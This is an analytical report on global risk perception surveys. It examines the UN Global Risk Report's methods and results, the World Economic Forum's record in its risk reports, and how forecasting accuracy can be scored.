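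The survey ran online from February to May 2024 and took about 25 minutes to complete. The LRF Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk led its design and analysed the answers, according to the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025). The United Nations selected invitees for their professional experience in risk and told them they needed no specialist knowledge of any particular danger. It approached governments, academics, UN staff, campaign groups with consultative status at the UN, and companies in its business network, the Global Compact.

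The survey received 1,786 responses, of which 675 were discarded. Of these, 144 came from people who had not consented to take part, 511 were too incomplete, 6 were duplicates from governments that had already answered, and 14 did not fit clearly into one group or region. The remaining 1,111 respondents came from 136 countries.

Only 83 of the 1,111 respondents answered for a member state. The UN counted one response per government, so 110 governments are missing from the results. Risk experts and academics made up 39 per cent of respondents and civil society groups 35 per cent. Some 46 per cent came from Europe and Northern America, where about 14 per cent of the world's people live, and 7 per cent came from Central and Southern Asia, where about a quarter live. The top-ten list for Oceania reflects the views of 27 people. The UN does not describe any weighting to correct for these imbalances.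 They probably did not determine the top of the ranking, because respondents in every region were very worried about the environment, but they could easily have changed the order further down.

### How the scores work

Every respondent rated all 28 risks twice on a scale from 1 to 7. The first rating was for how likely the risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The second was for how severe the effects would be if it happened, from "no impact at all" to "extremely severe". (The World Economic Forum asks its respondents to rate severity over one, two and ten years instead.)

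The UN combined the likelihood and severity ratings into an importance score. It calls this score a "compound measure" without giving the formula, but it must have multiplied the two ratings, which gives a maximum of 49. The published scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, and adding the ratings could give no more than 14.

Climate change inaction came first with 37.2, which corresponds to ratings of about 6.1 for both likelihood and severity. Space-based events came last with 23.4, or about 4.8 for each. The average respondent considered everything on the list fairly likely and fairly severe, and the top and bottom risks differ by only a little over one point on each scale. The risks in fourth to eighth place all scored between 34.3 and 35.0. The UN published no margins of error, so their order is not very informative.

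The preparedness score is the average rating of multilateral institutions' ability to identify, reduce and mitigate a risk. (Multilateral institutions are bodies through which governments decide things together, such as the UN and its agencies.) Reducing a risk means making it less likely, and mitigating it means limiting the harm and helping people recover. For a space-based event the three ratings were 3.8, 3.4 and 3.6, so the preparedness score is:

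(3.8 + 3.4 + 3.6) / 3 = 3.6

This was the lowest score for any risk. The highest was 4.8, for climate change inaction. To keep the questionnaire short, the UN asked each person to rate preparedness for only five randomly chosen risks. As a result, fewer than 200 people on average rated preparedness for each risk, and only about 15 of them answered for a government.

Across all the risks, respondents gave institutions 4.7 for identifying dangers but only 4.1 for both reducing and mitigating them. The ozone and climate assessments support this judgement, since governments have often failed to act on good warnings.

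At least one preparedness score looks wrong. The three ratings for misinformation and disinformation are 4.3, 3.4 and 3.8, which average 3.8, but the UN printed 4.0. The corrected figure would move this risk from fourth-lowest to second-lowest, above only space-based events.

### Which risks became "global vulnerabilities"

The main result of the first edition is a list of 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important and institutions poorly prepared for. Misinformation and disinformation stood out most. The other ten fall into three groups:

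- natural resource shortages, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and large-scale pollution
- new pandemics, biorisks and the mass movement of people
- cybersecurity breakdown, AI and other frontier technologies, and the concentration of power in technology companies.

The UN identified the vulnerabilities by plotting each risk's importance against preparedness for it and shading the part of the chart where importance was high and preparedness low. It did not publish a cut-off for either score. A note under the chart calls the vulnerabilities "a product" of the two scores, but this cannot mean multiplication, because climate change inaction would then rank as the greatest vulnerability partly for having the highest preparedness score.

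The published scores suggest that the UN did not apply one consistent rule:

| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Mass movement of people | 33.2 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Spread of criminal, terrorist and other non-state groups | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
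| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based event | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

Respondents considered the spread of non-state groups as important as the concentration of technological power, and thought institutions were less prepared for it. Large-scale war scored higher than biorisks for importance and the same for preparedness. Any selection rule that used only these scores and included biorisks and power concentration would also have included large-scale war and the spread of non-state groups. The UN may have preferred risks that formed a neat group within one category.

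As a result, the 2025 edition presented disinformation, the environment, disease and technology as the world's weak points. War was missing from the list, although its scores were good enough to include it. A year later, war was the main subject of the second edition.

### What the method does to unlikely catastrophes

Multiplying two ratings does not give expected harm, although it resembles the standard method of multiplying an event's probability by the damage it would do. A likelihood rating of 2 does not mean that an event is a third as probable as one rated 6.

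Suppose that a nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and would kill 2 billion people. A respondent might rate it 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity, for a score of 14. Suppose that a form of water pollution has a 90 per cent chance of killing 5 million people. The same respondent might rate it 6 for likelihood and 5 for severity, for a score of 30. The pollution appears more than twice as important as the war. But the expected number of deaths is 200 million for the war and 4.5 million for the pollution, so the war is about 44 times worse by this measure.

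Both scales contribute to the error. The most likely risk can score at most seven times as high on likelihood as the least likely, while real probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands. The severity scale stops at 7, so a disaster that kills 50 million people can get the same rating as one that kills everybody. A global catastrophic risk therefore scores much lower for being unlikely, but no higher for being far worse than an ordinary disaster. For example, a civilisation-ending event that a respondent considers extremely unlikely scores 1 × 7 = 7, the same as an extremely likely event with no impact.

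Problems that already exist rank high for the same reason, because nobody doubts that they will happen by 2050. In the 2024 survey, 84 per cent of respondents thought disinformation was already doing significant harm to a large portion of humanity. The next four on this measure were rising inequalities, geopolitical tensions, climate change inaction and large-scale pollution. All five were among the seven most important risks.

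Space-based events show how the problem also affects the list of vulnerabilities. The UN's definition covers both solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, and asteroid impacts, the largest of which could end civilisation. Respondents had to give one rating for everything from a disrupted radio signal to a mass extinction. They ranked the category last for importance, so it stayed off the list despite having the worst preparedness score.

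A better scale would make each step represent a tenfold change in probability or in deaths. Adding the two ratings would then rank risks by expected deaths, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Britain's National Risk Register uses a similar scale for likelihood, with bands that end at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. A tenfold scale would be harder for respondents to use, since few people can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. But rough guesses at the order of magnitude would still be more useful than ratings on a scale that cannot show the difference.

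### The case for measuring perceptions

The UN defends the survey by arguing that perceptions influence what governments, companies and civil society do, reflect what people value most, and determine how much support a policy will get. It accepts that technical risk assessments also matter, and proposes repeating the survey as a "barometer" of whether institutions are adapting.

Officials can use the survey to learn which views they will have to change. An official who wants money for asteroid detection, for example, will first have to persuade colleagues who consider asteroids the least important of 28 risks. Negotiators could also use differences between regions to see where an agreement would be hard to reach. In 2024, respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than people elsewhere did, and those in North Africa and Western Asia were especially worried about war.

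The defence does not justify using perceptions to decide which risks to tackle first, which the UN also recommends when it calls the vulnerabilities "important pointers for prioritizing action". When the UN asked respondents what prevents better management of risks, "incorrect prioritisation" was the fourth most common answer, after weak governance, lack of political consensus and lack of trust. If the people in and around international institutions have been setting the wrong priorities, surveying the same people is unlikely to correct those priorities.

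The UN had two ways to reduce this problem but published neither result. The Denver researchers had estimated the likelihood of each candidate risk from the literature. Printing their estimates beside the survey scores would have shown where concern and evidence diverge, which is probably the most useful thing a perception survey can reveal. The UN also asked respondents to rank the five risks that multilateral institutions should address first, with five points for the first choice and one for the fifth. Someone who thought nuclear war unlikely, but worth preventing above everything else, could rank it first.

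### The second edition

The UN published the second report on 15 September 2026, after surveying 1,300 people in 155 countries about the same 28 risks. Respondents answered between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The results were less than five months old when published, while the first edition's were more than a year old.

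Climate change inaction is still the most important risk overall, the United Nations reports, although environmental risks as a category have become slightly less important to respondents. Political risks moved to the centre. The largest change was in imminence, meaning how soon people expect a risk to do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) lists the biggest movements:

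| Risk | Change in imminence rank since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Large-scale war | Up 16 places |
| Global financial crisis | Up 12 |
| Supply chain collapse | Up 12 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | Up 7 |
| Biorisks | Down 8 |
| Natural resource shortages | Down 8 |
| Large-scale pollution | Down 10 |
| Biodiversity decline | Down 17 |

Respondents rated climate inaction the most important risk, but many readers will have come away thinking it was war. The UN's own news service ran the story under a headline stating that the world fears major war more than any other global risk, and wrote that war "tops their list of fears", though the same article gives the climate result further down. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reprinted the article, and dpa-AFX's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) repeated the claim about war to investors.

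The article also says that war climbed 16 places "up the rankings", without mentioning that the ranking was for imminence. War was already tenth in importance in 2024, so it cannot have climbed 16 places in that ranking. Respondents in 2024 also did not see war as the "distant hypothetical" that the article describes. That year, 34 per cent expected large-scale war to do widespread harm within one to seven years, and others may have thought it was already doing so.

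allAfrica reports that war was the only risk to rank in the top six for importance, imminence, connections with other risks and lack of preparedness. War and geopolitical tensions are now among the ten most important risks in all seven regions.

Of the respondents, 36 per cent expected large-scale war to have such effects within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 1,300 respondents believed that the chance of such a war within a year was 30 per cent, each might reasonably choose a later date, and the share expecting it within a year would be zero. The first edition has no figure comparable to the 36 per cent, because the next option after "currently occurring" in the 2024 questionnaire was "in 1–7 years". If the UN changed the answer options, that may explain part of the change in rank.

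When scores are close, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. In the 2024 importance table, a risk in eighteenth place would have risen to tenth by gaining 2 points out of 49, or roughly a fifth of a point on each seven-point scale. Comparing each risk's average rating in both years would show how much opinion changed.

Concern about AI and other frontier technologies, and about the power they concentrate, also rose sharply. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Respondents had finished answering before the serious incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, so it cannot explain the rise, though they could not say what kind of event to expect. They ranked AI 24th out of 28 for institutional preparedness, slightly worse than in 2024, and cybersecurity breakdown 26th.

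### Why concern about pandemics fell

Biorisks and new pandemics fell more in perceived importance than any other risk. In 2024 at least one of the two was in the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Sub-Saharan Africa. By 2026 neither was in the top ten anywhere.

The danger itself is unlikely to have changed enough in two years to explain the fall. At least five influenza or coronavirus pandemics have begun since 1918, in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020. At that rate, the chance of another by 2050 was about 71 per cent in 2024 and about 68 per cent in 2026, because two fewer years remained. The estimate is crude, but the shorter time left before the survey's 2050 deadline clearly accounts for very little of the fall.

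Better defences could have made pandemics less likely or less harmful, but it would be odd if respondents had concluded that the danger was much lower while the Secretary-General's own advisers were warning about mirror life. In *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026), an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Amanda Wolthuizen of Imperial College London writes that AI has cut some work on detecting and analysing pathogens from weeks to hours. She also argues that the threat from deliberately released pathogens is growing and that surveillance and response systems are struggling to keep pace.

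The two surveys also had different respondents, which could have changed the result. If fewer respondents in 2026 came from Sub-Saharan Africa, where concern about pandemics had been highest, the overall score would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because pandemics dropped out of the top ten in every region that had ranked them there.

Fading memory fits the evidence best. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. COVID-19 was still recent in early 2024, and by 2026 wars and AI were receiving far more attention. The UN seems to agree, since it introduces the result by remarking that "attention has shifted" six years after the pandemic. The UN Global Risk Report cautions that environmental risks that fall in the ranking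 may have become less visible without becoming less dangerous, and that less visible problems often lose funding. The same surely applies to pandemics. However, the survey did not ask people why they had changed their ratings, so the fading-memory explanation remains an inference.

If this is right, the importance score partly measures how much people have recently heard about a danger. Governments that followed the score would spend the most on pandemics just after one ended, and less as the next one approached.

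### Three commitments and later uses

According to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, Guterres pledged in the first edition to immediately create a task team on risks in the "information ecosystem", finalise procedures for responding to complex global shocks by December 2025, and publish a second Global Risk Report by December 2026.

He kept the third promise more than three months before the deadline. He had also promised that the new edition would report progress in reducing global risks, but the published key findings cover only perceptions of those risks.

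The survey had little influence on the procedures for global shocks, which come from Action 54 of the Pact for the Future. Governments adopted the Pact ten months before the first report appeared. The UN had told respondents that it would publish their answers before the summit that adopted the Pact, but it missed that date, so governments negotiated the Pact without the results.

The task team is the commitment most closely linked to a finding, because disinformation was the vulnerability that stood out most. It was to study how false information affects the UN's own work, through research, risk assessment and response. Two months later the UN's communications department published *From Principles to Practice* (2025), which cites the Global Risk Report and sets out a working method with the same three parts. The department's existing information integrity team wrote it, and there is no clear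 public sign that Guterres created a separate team. The work also began before the survey. Guterres had launched global principles on the subject in June 2024, and Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reported when the first edition came out that the department was already assessing how disinformation affected the UN. The survey probably gave this work more prominence and a useful statistic.

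Other organisations have mostly used the findings to support positions they already held. The Independent Panel, which campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, welcomed the first edition in *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* as a sign that the world is still vulnerable. The group's case for preparedness is as strong as it was in 2025, but anyone who used the survey to make it now has to explain why the next edition shows much less concern. United Nations University's *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) opens with the finding on disinformation, then recommends coalitions of UN agencies on particular subjects, such as public health and elections.

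Some users have also made the survey results sound more official than they are. In *Disinformation Is a Global Risk*, an article from the UN office that coordinates development work, Azevedo calls disinformation the threat countries feel least prepared to address. But space-based events had a lower preparedness score, and more than nine in ten respondents were not answering on behalf of a country.

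None of these uses is evidence that the survey changed a decision by a government or UN body. Guterres himself did not keep closely to its results. The day after the second edition appeared, he told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). The first two match prominent findings of the survey, but inequality is not among its key findings, and his list left out large-scale war, which had risen more than any other risk.

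## How accurate the World Economic Forum's risk reports have been

The UN has surveyed people about global risks only twice, too few times to show whether respondents can anticipate dangers. The World Economic Forum has published a similar report every year since 2006, shortly before its January meeting in Davos. Its 21 editions span a financial crisis, a pandemic and several large wars, so there are plenty of events to compare them with.

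### Who answers and what they rate

The World Economic Forum surveyed people in its network in August and September 2025 for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302. Of the respondents, 38 per cent came from business, 24 per cent from academia, 13 per cent from civil society groups, and 10 per cent each from governments and international organisations. About 56 per cent lived in Europe or Northern America.

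Respondents first chose, from a list of 33 risks, the one they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They then rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, over the next two years and again over the next ten. The Forum ranks the risks by their average rating. Rating every risk takes 66 judgements, but the Forum kept responses from anyone who spent at least two minutes on the survey and answered at least one question beyond personal details. Only 1,105 people rated the severity of any risk.

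The phrase "likely impact" is ambiguous and seems to have confused respondents. They ranked "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" 28th for severity over a two-year period, well below "online harms" such as cyberbullying, which came 12th. Few people can believe that a nuclear attack would do less damage than cyberbullying, so respondents presumably ranked the weapons category low because they thought an attack unlikely. The ranking therefore mixes likelihood with severity, and nobody can separate the two.

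The Forum's surveys used to ask experts how likely each risk was, but the Forum had dropped that question by 2023. For the 2013 edition, experts rated the likelihood of 50 risks over the next decade on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013). The 2021 edition covered 35 risks, 12 of them new after COVID-19, and still used five-point scales for both likelihood and impact, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report*.

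Such changes make it hard to follow one risk over time. "Pollution", for example, entered the list in 2009 as air pollution and tiny particles from paint and cosmetics, and later grew to include oil spills and radioactive contamination. The mix of survey respondents has also changed. The Strategy Bridge criticised the 2021 survey because 73 per cent of respondents were men and only 2.2 per cent were under 30. In the 2026 survey the figures were 60 and 11 per cent. The newer sample is more balanced, but younger respondents worry more about the environment, so their larger share alone moves environmental risks up the ranking.

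### The results of January 2026

"Geoeconomic confrontation", which means governments using tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against one another, came first for 2026, with 18 per cent of respondents choosing it. War involving at least one state came second with 14 per cent. The rankings by severity were as follows:

| Rank | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather |
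| 2 | Misinformation and disinformation | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse |
| 3 | Societal polarisation | Critical change to Earth systems |
| 4 | Extreme weather | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 5 | State-based armed conflict | Harmful effects of AI |

Geoeconomic confrontation had risen eight places since the previous year in the ranking of risks over the next two years. Every environmental risk scored lower for two-year severity than before, but they still made up half of the top ten for the next decade. AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest gap between the two rankings. Half of the respondents expected a "turbulent" or "stormy" world over the next two years, and only 1 per cent expected a calm one.

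### Where pandemics stood before 2020

The first edition, in 2006, already discussed avian influenza. Costola, Donadelli and colleagues (2022), in *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices*, list the five highest risks in each edition from 2007 to 2019, and later reports extend the record:

| Edition | Position of pandemics or infectious diseases |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 4th by impact |
| 2008 | 5th by impact |
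| 2009 to 2014 | Outside the top five |
| 2015 | 2nd by impact |
| 2016 to 2019 | Outside the top five |
| 2020 | 10th by impact |
| 2021 | 1st by impact, 4th by likelihood |
| 2026 | 27th by severity over two years, 22nd over ten |

The jump in 2015 followed the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Respondents did not put pandemics or infectious diseases among the five most likely risks in any edition from 2007 to 2019. The Forum's staff were more alert to the risk than the people they surveyed. They warned in the 2016 report that Ebola would not be the last pandemic, as Emilio Granados Franco, who later became the report's lead author, pointed out in Knutson (2020), *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*.

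The 2020 edition came out on 15 January, eight days before the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan, and did not mention the new virus. The five risks that respondents rated most likely were all environmental. Respondents had answered before anyone knew of COVID-19, so it is fairer to judge them on whether they ranked pandemics in general sensibly.

Respondents were arguably right to leave pandemics out of the top five risks by likelihood. Four influenza pandemics began between 1918 and 2019, which suggests a chance of about one in three that another would begin in the next decade. Serious storms and floods were practically certain over the same decade, so it was correct to rank them higher. But the ranking did not show whether respondents thought the chance of a pandemic was 1 per cent or 35 per cent, and the difference matters a great deal to a health ministry.

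Respondents were less accurate about impact. They ranked infectious diseases below cyberattacks and water shortages, but COVID-19 then killed millions of people and caused the deepest global recession since the Second World War. Respondents in 2007 had judged the impact of infectious diseases more accurately.

The Forum's repeated mentions of pandemics also seem to have had little effect on its main audience, large companies. *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk* reports that most of America's 500 largest companies did not recognise the danger of epidemics two years before COVID-19. The Forum's president, Børge Brende, wrote in March 2020 that people tend to rate the risks they can easily see as the most threatening, and so overlook others.

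### How closely the rankings follow the news

Brende's explanation fits many of the Forum's results, because risks often reached the top just after something had gone wrong:

| Edition | Highest risk | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Asset price collapse (by likelihood) | Credit markets seized up in August 2007 |
| 2015 | Conflict between states (by likelihood) | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 |
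| 2016 | Large-scale involuntary migration (by likelihood) | More than a million refugees and migrants reached Europe in 2015 |
| 2023 | Cost of living crisis (over two years) | Prices rose sharply in 2022 |

Conflict between states first entered the Forum's list of the five most likely risks in 2015 and dropped out in 2017, five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Concern about living costs faded even faster. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), no economic risk has made the two-year top ten in either of the last two editions. War rose in a single year from eighth to first among the crises expected for 2025, and the Forum's staff acknowledged in *Global Risks 2025* that current wars made it "nearly impossible not to think about such events".

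The pattern is weaker in other editions. Income inequality was ranked the most likely risk from 2012 to 2014, and extreme weather held that position for several years from 2017, but no single event obviously explains either ranking. Granados Franco (2020) attributed the long shift from economic to environmental risks to greater knowledge of climate change as well as experience of it. Paying attention to recent events is also often reasonable, because wars and inflation tend to last.

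The best early result concerns the financial crisis. In January 2007, before the crisis began, respondents ranked a collapse in asset prices first by impact and fifth by likelihood. The other risks in that year's top five by impact were a retreat from globalisation, wars, pandemics and an oil price shock. These could also count as successes, because within ten years Britain had voted to leave the European Union, civil war had broken out in Syria, an influenza pandemic had spread around the world and oil had reached a record price.

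They could do so partly because the entries were broad. The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild compared with what most people mean by a global catastrophe, and whether one referendum amounts to a retreat from globalisation is a matter of judgement. The same year's list of the most likely risks looks less accurate. Its first entry, a breakdown of critical information infrastructure, did not happen on a global scale, and the sudden slump it listed for China's economy did not happen.

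### A study of nineteen editions

*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments* is the first detailed comparison of the Forum's reports from 2006 to 2024. It analyses the reports' wording, compares the text with the survey answers, and tests how well the ratings matched what happened.

The test of accuracy compared the reports' likelihood for each risk with a record of historical shocks. The two consistently failed to match in most categories of risk. The researchers warn that people who read the reports uncritically may make global risks worse, and they recommend ways to use the reports more carefully and to recalibrate them.

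This is good evidence against treating the Forum's ratings as probabilities, but weaker evidence that respondents were wrong. An average likelihood of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular number of events, so a comparison with past shocks depends on how researchers convert one into the other. It also depends on which events they count, because a database will contain hundreds of floods for each pandemic, however carefully people rated both. The most recent editions can hardly be tested this way because the Forum has stopped asking about likelihood.

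The other findings are about emphasis. Over time the Forum's writers used more technical language and presented risks as problems for regulators instead of reasons to change whole economic systems. This will trouble only readers who share the researchers' view that such systems need to change. The text also gave too much space to the economy and too little to environmental and social harm, compared with the survey answers. This finding is useful because it shows that the Forum's writers depart from their own respondents.

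An earlier attempt to test the ratings had a different weakness, because the experts were rating the decade after 2013 but the test used events from before it. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* combined the 2013 ratings of 50 risks with historical data on when such risks had materialised, to model how one crisis sets off another. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) explains that the researchers compared this model with 60 alternatives, including some that ignored the experts' likelihoods. A good fit to the historical data could reflect the experts' memory of recent events rather than their ability to predict future ones.

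### The Forum's own look back

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), the twentieth edition, has a chapter on how the Forum's rankings have changed. It gives each current risk's average position in the ten-year ranking since 2006 and how much that position varied. Biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025, and extreme weather has been in the top six since 2014. Technological risks varied most in rank, partly because the list kept changing. The 2006 list, for example, included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields.

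The chapter traces the history of opinion about risks but does not count how often those opinions proved right or wrong. The Forum's staff claim one success, writing that long-standing worries about conflict have "unfortunately been validated" by the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. They do not examine whether respondents had underrated pandemics before 2020, although COVID-19 was the largest shock of the period.

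At least one of the chapter's explanations appears to be wrong. The chapter suggests that armed conflict rose from 24th to seventh between 2010 and 2011 partly because civil war began in Syria in March 2011, but the 2011 edition came out in January, two months before the war. If the dates refer to editions, as they do elsewhere in the chapter, respondents became more worried about conflict before the Arab uprisings, and the Forum missed some evidence in its own favour.

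The Forum would reply that accuracy is the wrong test. According to the preface to the 2026 edition, the report "does not offer predictions" but describes a range of possible futures to help prevent the worst. That is a fair description of the long thematic chapters, because a scenario about a financial collapse can be useful even if the collapse never comes.

The World Economic Forum's risk survey asks respondents for predictions. One question asks which risk is "most likely" to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the Forum itself describes another part of the questionnaire as asking respondents to "predict" how the world will develop. News reports and company boards mostly use the rankings. If the Forum does not want people to read them as forecasts, it needs to explain how else to read a ranking of next year's most likely crises.

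### How to score a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast that names a definite event, a date and a probability. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 per cent chance, about ten should occur. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, because a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is well calibrated but does not show which days are more likely to be wet.

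The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also measures how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of a severe pandemic next year at 3 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. Their scores would be:

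| | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic begins | (1 − 0.03)² = 0.94 | (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 |
| No pandemic begins | 0.03² = 0.0009 | 0.10² = 0.01 |

If the true chance is 2 per cent a year, the first forecaster is much closer to the truth. The expected scores, before rounding, are:

Forecast of 3%: 0.02 × 0.9409 + 0.98 × 0.0009 = 0.0197

Forecast of 10%: 0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0260

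The difference is only 0.0063, so luck can easily hide it. Each year without a pandemic adds 0.0091 to the better forecaster's lead, but a single pandemic reduces it by 0.1309, more than she gains in 14 years without one. After ten years there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one pandemic has begun, which would put the worse forecaster ahead. Even after thirty years, he has about a 12 per cent chance of leading.

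COVID-19 alone is therefore too little evidence to judge how well the Forum's respondents, or anyone else, can forecast. Asking thirty independent questions about equally rare events would provide as much evidence in one year as asking one question every year would in thirty. Questions about more common events, such as whether a particular outbreak will spread to ten countries, distinguish good forecasters from bad ones even faster.

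### What scored forecasting has shown

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and published results for tens of thousands of them in 2005. From 2011, he and fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of several teams in a four-year forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence services' research agency. The tournament had hundreds of questions about world events, and the project's thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and updated them as news came in. The project easily beat its rivals and found that some people were consistently better forecasters than others. It called the top 2 per cent "superforecasters". Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the tournament did not show whether the same people could judge dangers decades away.

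In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that participants worked through four stages and had incentives both to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Some of the 172 questions covered the next few years and others the rest of the century, so the organisers could check whether people who were accurate on the short-term questions tended to hold particular views on the long-term ones.

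By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The largest errors concerned AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
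| Their score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the last question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent has a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6 per cent has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, however. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

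Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it was still no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue.

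The tournament also gives little basis for choosing between views of the distant future, because participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than the others. With only 38 answers, many on related subjects, the comparison could have missed a weak link. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent.

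These results are a reason not to expect too much from probabilities. Skilled people who had good reason to be accurate still failed to foresee the most important technological change of the period. But unlike the Forum's rankings, their forecasts can be checked, so anyone can see how wrong they were and correct for it, for example by giving more weight to recent trends in AI. The Forum's respondents may be making a similar mistake in ranking AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see the danger as distant, or that they count some of it under war or disinformation. No event in the next two years could show which explanation is right, or whether 30th was too low.

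### What a checkable risk report would contain

The Forum could make its survey much easier to check by adding a few precise questions to the existing ones. Many entries on its list have no moment at which they come true. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, criticise annual risk reports for mixing sudden events with long-term processes, and things that could happen with crises already under way. Inequality already exists, for example, so a forecaster can predict only how much it will change. For each risk, the survey would need an event that an outsider could confirm:

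| Entry on the Forum's list | A question that somebody could score |
|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | Will a newly identified disease kill more than 1 million people by the end of 2028? |
| State-based armed conflict | Will a war between two states that are now at peace kill more than 10,000 people by the end of 2028? |
| Asset bubble burst | Will a named index of world share prices fall by 30 per cent from its peak by the end of 2028? |
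| Inequality | Will the richest 1 per cent own a larger share of the world's wealth in 2028 than in 2026, according to a named database? |

The Forum would then have to publish:

- the probability that respondents gave to each event, with the spread of answers as well as the median
- the historical frequency of similar events, so that readers can see whether respondents improved on it
- a separate estimate of the harm if the event happened, in deaths or money
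- the same core questions every year, with any change of wording marked
- a score for every past forecast, including the embarrassing ones.

Respondents would find such questions harder than a seven-point scale, and many of them have little practice at forecasting. Based on the tournament, the Forum could use the median forecast and also ask a smaller panel with a proven record. A warning that led governments to prevent the event would still count as a bad forecast. This would probably be rare within two years, and the Forum could ask respondents to assume that current policies continue.

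At least one other risk survey has compared its old forecasts with later data, in the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Revisiting the forecasts made in the 2019 World Risk Poll report*. In Eastern Europe, the region that COVID-19 hit hardest on the foundation's measure, the share of people who felt less safe rose from 21 per cent in 2019 to 27 per cent in 2021, as the foundation's analysts had predicted. The foundation also reported that later answers from the region departed from the worldwide trend.

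The Forum already surveys more than a thousand people every year. If its next survey included ten questions asking for predictions that can be checked at the end of 2027, it could publish its first accuracy scores in January 2028.

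## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19

Business leaders and officials mostly ranked pandemics low in risk surveys before 2020, but the specialists who advise international bodies had warned for a decade that a new disease could spread around the world and that governments were not ready for it. COVID-19 then caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, by WHO's estimate of deaths above the normal number.

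### Ten years of reviews

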